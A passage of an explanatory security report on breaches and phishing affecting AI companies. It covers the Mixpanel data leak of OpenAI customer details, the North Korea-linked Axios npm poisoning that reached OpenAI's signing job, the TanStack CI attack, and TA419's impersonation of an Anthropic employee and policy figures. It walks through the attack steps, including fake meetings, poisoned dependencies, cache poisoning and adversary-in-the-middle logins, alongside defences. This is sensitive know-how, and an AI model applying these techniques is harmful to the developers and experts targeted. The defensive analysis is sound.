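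The other details make a message more believable. Suppose a developer in Lyon runs a small business on OpenAI's API and works in Firefox on a Mac. An attacker could send a false security alert that included the business's real ID number and the developer's usual city and browser. These details wouldn't prove that OpenAI had sent the alert, but people tend to trust a sender who knows things about their account. If the developer then typed a password and a code into a fake login page, the attacker could enter the real account, create an API key and use it at the developer's expense.

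Attackers could also have used the breach itself as a pretext, by sending fake notices while OpenAI was emailing customers about it. OpenAI told customers that they did not need to reset their passwords or replace their API keys, which made any message urging them to do so because of the Mixpanel breach suspicious. It also told them that it never asks for passwords, keys or verification codes by email, text or chat, and advised them to check that messages came from an official OpenAI domain.

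OpenAI recommended turning on MFA as well, but it did not single out passkeys, which would have protected the developer in Lyon.

An attacker could also have used the data against OpenAI's own staff. The sender of the 2024 SweetSpecter emails posed as a ChatGPT user and wrote from a free email address. An employee who looked for that person's account would probably have found nothing. With the Mixpanel data, an attacker could pose as a real customer and quote a real account number. No such attempt is publicly known.

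Some of the information will have gone out of date, since people move and change browsers. Names, work email addresses and account numbers last much longer, so the list could still be useful years after the theft.

### Follow-on phishing and extortion

Only one reported attempt seems to have a claimed link to the stolen data. Zebraline Group reported a social engineering attempt that it connected to the breach, according to Rankiteo's *OpenAI and Mixpanel*, a brief summary of a Bloomberg Law story about Zebraline's lawsuit. The summary does not describe the message, its date or the evidence for the link. It also wrongly lists the breach under August 2024, so it isn't a careful source. Such a link is hard to prove because most business email addresses have leaked from several places. A message that quoted an OpenAI organisation ID would be much better evidence than one that only used the right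 name.

Phishing that imitates OpenAI has continued. *Phishing Campaigns Targeting AI Solutions Providers* (Mertens, 2026) describes an email from the end of July 2026 that posed as a ChatGPT billing message and tried to collect payment details. Mertens does not connect the email to Mixpanel. Such phishing doesn't require stolen data, because so many businesses and individuals pay for ChatGPT that a sender could reach plenty of them with any large mailing list.

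The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody has used the data. People who recognise a phishing email usually delete it, and those who fall for one rarely learn where the sender got their name.

It is also unclear who carried out the theft. In December 2025 the extortion group ShinyHunters threatened to release Pornhub users' viewing records, which were said to have come from Mixpanel. TechCrunch's *Hacking group says it's extorting Pornhub after stealing users' viewing data* reports that the group said it had so far sent an extortion email only to Pornhub and would not reveal how many other companies were involved. According to Security Affairs' *Pornhub targeted in extortion attempt following Mixpanel breach exposing user activity*, Mixpanel did not believe the records came from its November breach, because a legitimate account at Pornhub's parent company had last accessed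 them in 2023. Pornhub then withdrew its statement blaming Mixpanel, according to Cyber Daily's *Watch that supply chain* (2025).

The extortion is therefore poor evidence that ShinyHunters broke into Mixpanel. There is also little reason to think that whoever broke in was looking for AI secrets. The other known victim, CoinTracker, helps people track their cryptocurrency, and a list of its users would appeal to thieves after money. OpenAI may have lost data simply because it was one of Mixpanel's customers.

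### Whether OpenAI answers for the data

OpenAI wrote that the incident "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems", and nothing published contradicts this. The statement was useful to customers because an intruder inside OpenAI might have reached their chats and keys. The texts went to Mixpanel's employees, whom OpenAI's own defences did not cover.

OpenAI's customers had given their details to OpenAI, and few of them would have known that Mixpanel had a copy. They had no say in how Mixpanel trained its staff or secured its logins. OpenAI chose Mixpanel and could decide what data to send it. According to TechCrunch, the data Mixpanel holds depends on how each of its clients sets up the collection, and analytics companies are meant to identify people by a random-looking code instead of a name.

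Mixpanel failed to keep the attacker out, but the strongest criticism of OpenAI is that it made the theft more harmful than necessary by giving Mixpanel users' names and email addresses. OpenAI said it used Mixpanel to understand how people used its product. That required recognising returning users, but it is hard to see why it required their names and email addresses. If OpenAI had sent only a code for each person and kept the key that matched codes to people, the attacker would have got a list of browsers and cities with no way to contact anyone. Names may have made some tasks easier, such as looking into one customer's problem, but OpenAI has not given a reason for including them.

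The courts have not settled who is responsible. On December 1, 2025, a California resident, Jon Woodard, sued OpenAI and Mixpanel, arguing that they had a duty to safeguard users' data. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, OpenAI asked the court to send the claims to individual arbitration under terms it argued bind all its users, and Mixpanel argued that the claims against it should fail because the plaintiffs were OpenAI's customers, not its own. If both arguments had succeeded, users could not have sued Mixpanel, which lost their data, and could have pursued OpenAI only individually, in private arbitration. The plaintiffs dropped the case before replying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, so Woodard can sue again.

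In Zebraline's suit, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the claims of breach of confidence and unjust enrichment but allowed Zebraline to refile its negligence claim, Rankiteo reports. The ruling leaves open whether a company in Mixpanel's position owes a duty of care to its customers' customers.

### OpenAI's changes and Mixpanel's second breach

OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its services and then stopped using the company. It also announced wider security reviews of its other suppliers and stricter requirements for all of them. The reviews could do more good than dropping Mixpanel, because attackers can send deceptive text messages to any supplier's employees. However, OpenAI's notice did not specify the new requirements or include a commitment to send suppliers less personal data. OpenAI has not cut all ties with Mixpanel, as it offers a plugin that lets ChatGPT users analyse their own Mixpanel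 data.

A year later, attackers broke into Mixpanel again. KBY Technologies' *Mixpanel Breach* (2026) reports that they began exploiting a flaw in open-source software on November 26, 2026, and that Mixpanel noticed suspicious activity four days later. The attackers did not deceive staff. Mixpanel began emailing the customers it knew to be affected on December 4, but had not disclosed how many there were or what the attackers had taken. OpenAI had stopped adding to Mixpanel's data when it left in 2025, but did not say in its notice whether Mixpanel had deleted what it already held.

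## A deceived software maintainer and OpenAI's signing keys, 2026

On March 31, 2026, an automated job at OpenAI downloaded a malicious copy of Axios, an open-source JavaScript library. The job had access to the certificate that identifies OpenAI's Mac apps as genuine. Attackers linked to North Korea had published the copy by deceiving the library's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, who did not work for OpenAI. OpenAI could drop Mixpanel and set stricter terms for its other suppliers, but users of open-source software normally have no contract that entitles them to ask how its maintainer protects his computer.

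Axios is a library, meaning ready-made code that programmers build into their own software, and many use it to request data from web servers. Google's report on the attack, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), put downloads of the library's main version at more than 100 million a week. The library is unrelated to the news outlet Axios, which published *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026).

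### Two weeks of friendly contact

Saayman described the deception in a post-mortem, which Willison (2026) quotes in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*. The attackers posed as the founder of a company that was real and well known, according to The Hacker News (2026), and copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a working Slack workspace with channels that shared the company's LinkedIn posts. The workspace also had profiles of the company's team and of other open-source maintainers, which Saayman presumes were fake. The maintainers' profiles may have been the most persuasive detail, because they suggested that his peers already trusted the company.

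The attackers then scheduled a Microsoft Teams meeting that several people seemed to be attending. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan.

Saayman's is the only account of these two weeks, and anyone who has been fooled has some reason to stress how clever the trick was. But his account fits what others have reported. On February 9, about five weeks before the attackers first contacted him, Google's security subsidiary Mandiant published *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026), which describes a similar attack. Saayman linked to it in his post-mortem. According to the report, the attackers wrote from a cryptocurrency executive's hijacked Telegram account and sent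 the victim a link to book a meeting, which led to a fake Zoom page. The "meeting" appeared to have sound problems, and the victim ran commands that were supposed to fix them. The victim also reported seeing what looked like a deepfake of another company's chief executive, though Mandiant found no evidence to confirm this.

Several other maintainers came forward after the Axios attack. SecurityWeek reports that the people targeted maintain hundreds of packages with billions of downloads. Two of them described in some detail how they avoided infection:

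- **Pelle Wessman** accepted an invitation to record a podcast and joined a fake copy of the recording service Streamyard. An error message asked him to download an app, which he refused to run. The attackers then asked him to run a command instead. When he refused that too, they erased their conversations with him.
- **Jean Burellier** heard from a supposed company representative on LinkedIn, joined two Slack workspaces and then a fake Teams call. He declined the "update" and suggested another time for the call. The attackers removed him from the workspaces and deleted the conversations.

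These details come from The Hacker News. Hackread's *UNC1069 Targets Node.js Maintainers via Fake LinkedIn, Slack Profiles* states that the attackers tricked Wessman into downloading a virus, which suggests that the attack on him succeeded. The two accounts could both be right if he downloaded the file but didn't run it.

The attackers continued after Axios made the news. Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* reports that another maintainer, Matteo Collina, nearly fell for a Slack message on April 2.

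### Three hours on npm

The trojan gave the attackers Saayman's login for npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages. They changed the email address on his account to their own and published two poisoned versions of Axios. Solar Designer (2026), in a post to a security mailing list, copied out the timeline from Saayman's post-mortem:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30, 05:57 | The attackers publish a package called plain-crypto-js |
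| March 31, 00:21 | They publish Axios 1.14.1, which requires a new version of that package |
| About 01:00 | They publish Axios 0.30.4 with the same addition, and outsiders report the first detections |
| 01:38 | Another contributor to the project proposes marking both versions as unsafe and contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes both versions |

The attackers left the working code of Axios unchanged but added one line, for plain-crypto-js, to the file that lists the other packages Axios needs. When someone installs a package, npm fetches everything on that list and runs any installation scripts it finds. Microsoft found that the script in plain-crypto-js downloaded a trojan suited to Windows, Mac or Linux, then deleted itself and put a clean file in its place. The March 30 version of plain-crypto-js had been harmless, and Microsoft thinks the attackers published it to give the package a history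 and make it less suspicious.

An employee of the security firm StepSecurity reported the packages to npm and posted a warning on the project's GitHub page. Other users posted warnings too. The attackers used Saayman's account to delete such posts until the other contributor pointed out that they were disappearing.

SentinelOne's *Securing the Supply Chain* estimates that people and automated systems downloaded the poisoned versions 600,000 times, and it puts the first infection 89 seconds after publication. SentinelOne sells protection against such attacks, but the estimate is plausible. At 100 million downloads a week, Axios is normally downloaded about 1.8 million times in three hours, and many projects are set to install an older version. The number of infected computers was probably much lower, because one machine can download a package many times.

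### How firm the link to North Korea is

Google attributes the attack to a group it calls UNC1069, and Microsoft to one it calls Sapphire Sleet. Microsoft says the two overlap, so the companies are tracking much of the same activity but may differ on exactly what belongs to the group.

Larsen and colleagues base their attribution partly on the trojan, a developed version of one that UNC1069 had used before. Both versions identify themselves to their server in the same unusual way and hide in the same place on a Mac. Larsen and colleagues also saw a connection to the attackers' server from a VPN address that the group had used earlier. Microsoft linked the account that created plain-crypto-js to Sapphire Sleet's infrastructure. No single item is conclusive, but two companies with different data reached the same answer, and the fake meeting matches what Mandiant had already published about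 the group. This public evidence is firmer than any offered for SweetSpecter's link to China.

Both companies think the group mainly wants money. Microsoft says the group also looks for technology and intellectual property, though only in connection with cryptocurrency trading.

Cris Thomas of the security firm Semgrep doubts that attributing attacks helps defenders much. *AWS Blames North Korean Group for npm Supply Chain Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes his view that defenders should learn a group's techniques and leave it to governments to determine which country the group is from. The advice is sound for someone configuring a build system, but the attackers' identity mattered to OpenAI because it affected what they might do with the stolen access.

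### What the signing certificate protects

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on April 10, describes how the poisoned version of Axios reached OpenAI. The company uses GitHub Actions, a service that runs programming steps automatically, in signing the Mac versions of ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its browser Atlas. One of these automated jobs downloaded and ran the poisoned version, Axios 1.14.1, without any employee having to open a message or approve anything.

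Code signing lets a computer check who made a program. The developer holds a secret key and a certificate from Apple that ties the key to the developer's name. The developer uses the key to compute a signature from the program's contents. A Mac can check this signature without knowing the key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the program since it was signed. Apple also requires notarization, in which the developer sends the signed program to Apple for an automated malware scan. By default, a Mac blocks a downloaded program that Apple has not notarized.

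OpenAI's job had access to both the signing certificate and the notarization material. A thief with both could have signed malware as OpenAI and submitted it to Apple under OpenAI's name. If the malware passed Apple's scan, Macs would have treated it as a genuine OpenAI app. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, quoted in CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*, compares this to "identity theft at the software level".

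Even with a valid signature, the thief would have had to persuade people to install the program, which this group already specialises in doing during calls. A file that a Mac accepted as ChatGPT would have worked better than an unknown "Teams update", especially on a victim careful enough to check who had signed it.

### Unlikely to be stolen, but replaced anyway

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied the certificate. It cited when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, the order of the steps and unspecified "other mitigating factors", but did not publish the times. Its explanation suggests that the malware ran before the certificate arrived and that the job ended before the attackers could do anything further.

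The trojan's design gives some support to OpenAI's conclusion. Larsen and colleagues found that the trojan reported to its server and then checked for instructions every 60 seconds. It could list files and run whatever commands the attackers sent, but none of the functions they describe searches for signing certificates automatically. The attackers would therefore have needed to send the right command while the job was still running, when many other infected machines were also contacting their server. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's conclusion, because the company did not name the forensics firm it hired or publish the firm's findings.

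OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. This was the right decision, because a company can't retrieve a copied key but can make it useless. OpenAI published new versions of its apps and worked with Apple to stop anyone from notarizing new software under the old certificate. It also checked past notarizations and found no unexpected ones. Because Apple records every notarization, this is good evidence that no thief used the key to get malware notarized, which would have been the most dangerous kind of misuse. A thief could still have signed malware without notarizing it, but a Mac would have blocked it unless the user overrode the warning.

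OpenAI waited until May 8 to fully revoke the old certificate because revoking it immediately could have stopped people from installing genuine apps or opening them for the first time. The delay carried little risk because notarization was already blocked, and OpenAI promised to act sooner if it saw any misuse.

The deadline gave every Mac user of ChatGPT a real reason to expect an urgent update from OpenAI, and a scammer could have sent them a fake one. OpenAI told users to update only inside the app or from its official pages, and warned them about installers offered through emails, texts or ads. No such scam appears to have been publicly reported.

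The public learned of the incident ten days after it happened. OpenAI has not said when it discovered the download, or whether its monitoring detected it or someone found it by searching the logs after reading about Axios.

### The two settings

OpenAI blamed a misconfigured job and gave much more detail about it than Google did about the theft from its customer database. The job referred to one of its components by a "floating tag", a label that the component's publisher can move to a newer version at any time. OpenAI could have used a hash instead, which identifies one exact version. The job also had no minimum release age, a setting that blocks packages published too recently.

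Waiting a day before installing new releases would have been enough, because npm removed the poisoned versions within three hours. Pinning a package to a specific version would also have worked, unless that package itself fetched the newest Axios. Microsoft therefore recommends pinning both a project's direct dependencies and the packages they bring in.

A project that locks its dependencies to specific versions gets no security fixes until someone updates it, and a waiting period delays urgent fixes along with everything else. Waiting would not simply shift the infection to whoever installs first, because security firms examine new packages themselves. They and other outsiders detected the poisoned Axios release in about 40 minutes.

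Waiting does little against a more patient attacker. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes people who publish a useful package and maintain it for weeks or months before adding anything harmful. Others keep the harmful code on a server they control and switch it on later, so the package never changes. To guard against these attackers, a company would have to limit what a package can do once it runs, for example by installing packages in one job and signing the finished app in another that runs no outside code.

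### TanStack, six weeks later

On May 11, 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into TanStack, a collection of open-source tools for building web applications, and malware reached OpenAI again. The attackers do not appear to have deceived anyone.

TanStack had already adopted much of the usual security advice. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, which summarises the project's own post-mortem, reports that every maintainer used MFA and that the attackers stole no maintainer's account. The project's release job obtained a new short-lived token each time it ran, so there was no permanent publishing password to steal.

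The attackers made the project's own automation publish for them:

1. They made a copy of the project under an unrelated name and proposed a change from it, as any outsider may.
2. The proposal set off an automated job, which gave the attackers' code access to the project's cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse.
3. They left malicious files there and waited for the project's own release job to load them.
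4. Their code then read the release job's token from the computer's memory and used it to publish.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) confirms that there were two for each package.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* names the attackers as TeamPCP, which had poisoned several other software projects in March. Datadog Security Labs had already compared methods and judged with "reasonable confidence" that those March attacks were unrelated to the one on Axios. The two incidents at OpenAI therefore appear to be the work of different groups.

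The damage at OpenAI was greater the second time, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026):

| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Person deceived | The library's lead maintainer | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Where the malware ran at OpenAI | An automated signing job | Two employees' devices |
| Confirmed theft | None | Some credentials from internal code repositories |
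| Signing material at risk | Mac | Mac, iPhone, Windows and Android |
| Time until OpenAI told the public | 10 days | 2 days |
| Deadline for Mac users to update | May 8 | June 12 |

OpenAI said that the thieves took only "limited credential material" and no other information or code, and that it had seen no misuse of what they took. It did not say whether the signing certificates were among the stolen credentials. In April it had judged the theft of a certificate unlikely, but in May it made no such judgement, saying only that the affected repositories included certificates and that it was replacing them as a precaution.

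The two employees' accounts had access to the repositories that held those certificates. An attacker who tricked either employee into installing a trojan might also have reached the certificates, so the weakness matters for phishing as well as for poisoned packages.

OpenAI also said it had been introducing new protections in stages since the Axios incident, including a minimum release age and software to check where packages come from. The two devices "did not have the updated configurations that would have prevented the download". That claim is plausible, because a minimum release age blocks new releases no matter how attackers publish them. It is also an uncomfortable admission, because 41 days had passed since the poisoned Axios download. Changing the settings on every developer's computer takes time, and doing it all at once can stop people from working. But the computers of people who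 could open repositories with signing certificates should have been among the first to be updated, and OpenAI has not explained how it chose the order.

Checking where a package came from would probably have caught the poisoned versions of Axios but not those of TanStack. Microsoft noticed that the Axios versions lacked the records that the project's normal release process leaves behind. The TanStack versions had valid records because the project's real release process had produced them.

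### Whether OpenAI was the target

Some commentary suggests that the Axios attackers were targeting OpenAI. *OpenAI Revokes macOS Certificate After Axios Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes OpenAI's signing job as "targeted" in a headline. Security Arsenal's *OpenAI macOS Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) says that the job "was manipulated" into downloading the poisoned version, which sounds as if someone had tampered with the job itself. The article also gives March 31 as the date of OpenAI's disclosure, but that was the date of the attack.

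OpenAI described no tampering and said the job accepted a new version, as it was set up to do. Neither Larsen and colleagues nor Microsoft mentions OpenAI as a target, but this proves little because both published more than a week before OpenAI disclosed anything.

Trend Micro saw signs of the malware at organisations in government, finance, retail, healthcare, manufacturing and several other sectors. Datadog found that some of its own software components were affected. The attackers also approached the maintainers of many other popular packages, and there is no sign that they chose these packages for their connection to AI companies.

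The malware also suggests that the attackers had not planned the attack around OpenAI's signing job. If they had, they would presumably have written a program to look for the certificate and copy it as soon as it appeared. They used a general-purpose trojan and, if OpenAI is right, missed the certificate because of the order in which the job happened to run.

The group's other attacks fit this pattern. In July, Amazon linked the group, with medium confidence, to the poisoning of three more npm packages in 2025. Two of them, debug and chalk, reached roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Amazon reasons that a group seeking money gains far more by compromising a few very popular packages than by attacking organisations one at a time. Its post originally implied that the attackers had deceived a maintainer in every case, and Muncaster repeated this. Amazon later clarified that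 it had meant only debug, chalk and Axios, not the small typo-crypto package, which it thinks was a trial run.

In June 2026, Microsoft attributed an attack on Mastra, a set of tools for building AI agents, to the same group. *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the malware searched for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, along with browser history and general details of the computer, although the attack was also a good chance to look for AI secrets. Microsoft has not explained how the attackers took over the Mastra maintainer's account, so deception is only suspected. *Rust Supply Chain Attack Linked to North Korean Hackers* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers linked to North Korea poisoned arrayref, a popular package for the programming language Rust, in August.

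OpenAI was therefore very probably one of many accidental victims. If the attackers had got the certificate, they might still have used it, because a group that sorts through thousands of infected machines for something to sell or use would have recognised OpenAI's name. Inman and Hernandez found that the group already uses identities and data stolen from victims to make its next approach more convincing.

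### What training could have changed

Training OpenAI's staff to recognise phishing could not have prevented the Axios download, because the attackers wrote to Saayman and the OpenAI job that installed their package ran unattended. Training in how to set up such jobs might have helped, but a company-wide default is more dependable because it also covers forgotten jobs. In the TanStack case, employees' devices downloaded a package with a valid release record, so nobody could reasonably have expected the employees to notice anything wrong.

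Better training for maintainers might have stopped the Axios attack, since Wessman and Burellier met the same trick and refused. But the usual training is poorly suited to this attack, because many courses teach people to be suspicious of urgency and this group works slowly. One researcher quoted by Hackread describes attackers who schedule a call for the following week and then postpone it by another, an approach the researcher calls "crazy disarming". The target is rushed only once the meeting has begun and other people seem to be waiting. Willison, an experienced developer, admits to clicking "yes" as quickly as possible in that situation to avoid joining late.

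Maintainers also have nobody to make sure they get the training. Many are volunteers with little time, and a company that depends on thousands of packages can't train the people behind all of them. Mandiant's free February report described the fake meeting in detail, but it did not protect Saayman.

Feross Aboukhadijeh, head of the security firm Socket and himself a target, pointed out that MFA no longer matters once the trojan is running, because the trojan gives the attackers the victim's publishing tokens and open browser sessions. He thinks publishing through short-lived tokens would not help either. Microsoft recommends that method, and Saayman included it in his list of changes, along with resetting all his devices and logins. Aboukhadijeh is right that someone who controls a maintainer's computer can still change the project's code and let the release job publish it. But they would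 have to make the change where other contributors can see it and have a chance to stop it.

Socket's own engineers were among the targets, so the approach is also used against company employees. For AI company staff who publish open-source code, a rule against installing anything or running a command because of a prompt in a meeting would be more useful than general advice about suspicious messages. If the call doesn't work, they can get the update from the software's own site or propose another time, as Burellier did, which a real business partner would have agreed to.

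## Attackers posing as an Anthropic employee and other AI experts, 2026

In February 2026, a few weeks before hackers posing as a company founder contacted Jason Saayman, a different group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank. From July 8, the group wrote to other policy experts, first as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist. All the known targets were policy experts, and there is no public sign that the group tried to deceive anyone at Anthropic.

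The security firm Proofpoint tracks the group as TA419 and considers it aligned with China. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes several campaigns in July to steal logins. Mascellino (2026) writes in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that Proofpoint's report was the first public one on TA419, although the group had been phishing staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the US and Japan since at least April 2025.

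The deception is well established, but its results are unknown. Otto (2026) notes in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* that Proofpoint did not identify any victims or say whether the group got into any accounts.

### The names TA419 borrowed

*Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the February email had the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". The US military's use of Claude was highly controversial at the time, so an analyst would probably have had views on it, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to ask for them. The topic also gave the sender an excuse for discretion, so an analyst who thought Anthropic was privately consulting outsiders might have hesitated to ask colleagues whether they had received the same email.

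The news reports do not name the employee or suggest that TA419 had broken into that person's real account. TA419 needed only a name and a believable email address because it was writing to one analyst, whereas the scammers who hijacked OpenAI employees' X accounts wanted to reach those employees' followers.

Parker had been principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Former officials are convenient to impersonate because their names still carry authority, but they no longer write from a government address, so a message from a private account looks normal.

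In July, the group invited some people to join a fictitious "AI Policy Advisory Committee". It asked others to contribute to a report on AI export controls and supply chains for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. Policy experts often receive genuine requests like these. The report request also made a link seem less suspicious, because contributors expect to receive a draft or a shared folder.

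*China-linked TA419 targets US AI policy experts in phishing* (Sugue, 2026) lists other names TA419 has used: Japan's defence minister, Shinjirō Koizumi; the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington; and the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association, which handles Japan's unofficial relations with Taiwan. Otto adds the World Economic Forum. The group seems to have picked the name that would mean most to each recipient, such as an Anthropic employee's for an analyst following the argument over Claude.

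### From an invitation to a stolen session

The July attack went through these steps:

1. The target receives an invitation with no malicious link in it.
2. If the target replies, the attackers send a shortened link that supposedly leads to more information.
3. The link passes through several other sites and ends at an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, which appears to hold some documents.
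4. When the target tries to open one, what looks like a separate browser window asks them to log in to Microsoft.
5. The fake site passes everything the target types to Microsoft in real time, and Microsoft accepts the login.
6. Microsoft sends back a session cookie, which the attackers keep.

The news accounts describe these steps for the July emails. The February approach was probably meant to continue in much the same way.

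The first message contains no link, which helps it get past mail filters. The 2024 SweetSpecter emails, by contrast, carried malware from the start. The attackers send the link only after the target has chosen to join the conversation, so people who ignore the invitation never see the link and cannot pass it to a security firm.

The address bar in the false browser window is only part of the page, so the attackers can make it display any address. This undermines the common advice to check the web address before typing a password. The browser's real address bar still shows the phishing site's address. A user can also test the login window by trying to drag it past the edge of the browser, which is impossible if the window is drawn inside the page.

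Security firms call this adversary-in-the-middle phishing because the attackers sit between the victim and the real service. TA419's page completes the login while the victim is still there to supply the MFA code, whereas an older kind of fake page only records a password for later use.

Mascellino reports that TA419's software also ticked "Keep me signed in" to make the stolen session last longer. An organisation that discovers such a theft should therefore end every open session on the account as well as changing the password.

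### Why a code fails and a passkey works

A code from a phone shows that the person logging in has the phone, but not which website they typed the code into. Microsoft receives the right password and a code that is still valid, and can't tell from either that they came through someone else's server.

Requiring the user to tap "approve" on a phone doesn't stop the attack, for the same reason. The user is trying to log in, so they expect the prompt. Some apps make the user enter a number shown on the login screen, but the fake page can display the number Microsoft sent. According to Markovic, the login would also pass conditional access checks, the additional rules an organisation sets for logins.

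When a user creates a passkey, their device makes two mathematically linked keys. It keeps one secret and gives the other to the website. To log the user in, the website sends a random number, and the device uses the secret key to compute a signature from that number and the site's address. The website checks the signature with the key it already has. The user never sees or types anything they could give to the wrong person.

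On TA419's page, this process fails at the first step. The browser checks the site's real address, not the one displayed in the false window, and will not use a passkey made for Microsoft on any other site. Even if the attackers forwarded Microsoft's random number, a signature made on their site would contain their address, so Microsoft would reject it. Changing the address afterwards would make the signature invalid.

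The login simply fails, which may also be the user's first hint that something is wrong.

Proofpoint recommended passkeys and similar methods, but these protect an account only if it no longer accepts weaker methods. If Microsoft still accepts a password and a code, the attackers can request those on their page instead of the passkey. An employer can turn off the weaker methods for work accounts, but this is harder to arrange for experts who do some of their work from a personal account.

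A passkey also can't stop a target from revealing information in the conversation before the link is sent. An analyst who sent a thoughtful answer about the military's use of Claude would have given a spy useful information without logging in to anything. TA419 clearly wanted more than this, since it also used a fake page.

### How Alex Engler noticed

At least one target, Alex Engler, recognised the deception. Engler, a former White House official who runs the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy, found the message slightly off and checked with others in the field, according to the Reuters story *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports Parker's statement that Engler was one of two people who received suspicious emails early on.

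Targets noticed the trick in few of the known cases. Pelle Wessman and Jean Burellier, the software maintainers who avoided infection, had already joined a fake recording session or call, whereas the message itself made Engler suspicious.

Checking with others probably mattered more than the initial doubt, because people can easily explain away a slightly odd email. Busy people write carelessly, and former officials change addresses. Someone who knows the supposed sender can ask her whether she wrote it, and another person with the same invitation can compare the wording. One person's question can also warn everyone who hears it, which is especially useful in a field spread over many think tanks, universities and law firms with no shared security team.

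TA419 relied on the field being small enough for its targets to recognise the names it used. The field's small size also made the deception easier to check, at least for someone with Engler's background. A junior analyst who had never met Parker or worked in government might not have known whom to ask, and might have been more flattered by the invitation.

Kuochun Hung, the chief operating officer of the Taiwanese media outlet Watchout, avoided a similar trap by stalling. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that someone posing as Yi-Shan Chen, the editor-in-chief of a Taiwanese magazine, contacted him. Hung suspects the person was a Chinese spy. "I played stupid," he said. "And then she gave up." Unlike Engler's enquiries, stalling would not by itself have alerted anyone else.

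Neither story shows how often people recognise such approaches as fake. Any targets TA419 deceived would be less likely to appear in the news than those who noticed the deception, because someone who logged in to the false OneDrive page may still not know it was false.

Proofpoint, quoted by Mascellino, advises individuals to treat unexpected approaches about their subject as a possible pretext and to verify them through "another independent medium". Engler did this, but doing it every time would be a lot of work for policy experts, who depend on hearing from strangers. A more practical rule would be to check before opening a link or logging in, since most of the danger begins there.

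A recipient could easily have checked whether the report existed by calling the Senate committee's public telephone number. After hackers posed as the chair of a House committee in 2025, the law firm Paul Hastings suggested that companies plan how to confirm a message from Congress quickly and rehearse with a fake request. It is harder for an outsider to confirm that someone works at Anthropic and sent a particular email. AI companies could help by publishing an address where people can forward a message to ask whether it is genuine.

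### How strong the link to China is

Reuters lists three kinds of evidence: malware, infrastructure and targets. The malware is the hardest to assess. Stan writes that some of the later messages carried "malware-laced files", but the more detailed accounts by Markovic, Mascellino, Otto and Sugue describe only a fake login page. Stan also gets Crebo-Rediker's first name wrong, so the mention of malware may be a mistake too. Proofpoint may have meant malware from other TA419 campaigns, or the phishing software itself.

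That software is weak evidence of TA419's nationality, because anyone can download the tool it adapted, and criminals steal Microsoft sessions too. UCSF's *PROOFPOINT IMPERSONATION* (2025), an alert from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a rental service for stealing Microsoft 365 logins and cookies to get past MFA. Criminals using it sent emails that imitated Proofpoint. TA419's changes to its tool could help researchers recognise the group again, but they don't show where the group works.

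Sugue reports that several of the servers shared a security certificate that the operators had issued themselves. Unrelated groups are unlikely to have the same certificate, so this is good evidence that the servers belonged to a single network, but it does not show that the network was in China. TA419 also hid its servers behind a commercial service and sent some emails through what appeared to be ordinary home internet connections, so the visible addresses are weak evidence of where its members were.

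The choice of targets is more informative. Many governments would like to read the email of US AI policy experts, but fewer would be as interested in Japanese defence and the body that manages Japan's relations with Taiwan. China is the most obvious candidate, but posing as an expert does not point to China in particular. *Social Engineering*, an entry in the public MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of hacking methods, notes that Star Blizzard also poses as experts in its targets' fields. Western governments attribute that group to Russian intelligence.

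Proofpoint may have stronger evidence that it has not published, and the number in TA419's name implies that Proofpoint had already observed much of the group's activity. But all the news accounts take the attribution from Proofpoint, whereas Google and Microsoft separately traced the Axios attack to overlapping North Korean groups. Engler and Parker provide independent evidence that the deceptive emails existed, but they could not trace who sent them.

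A "China-aligned" group could be an intelligence unit, a contractor or hackers who sell what they steal to the state. Markovic's headline calls these attackers "Chinese spies", but Otto notes that Proofpoint did not directly link the activity to the Chinese government.

SecurityWeek reports that Proofpoint identified another group, TA415, as a private government contractor in Chengdu operating under the company name Chengdu 404 Network Technology. Nobody has published anything comparable about TA419. On the public evidence, TA419 probably serves Chinese interests, but it is not known who employs its members.

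Otto reports that China has repeatedly denied conducting cyber espionage and accuses the United States of hacking Chinese targets. China responded similarly to the 2025 case involving the House committee chair, saying that such claims were meant to distract from America's own aggressive actions, according to SecurityWeek. As in the SweetSpecter case, the denial is too general to weigh against the evidence.

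### Policy or technology

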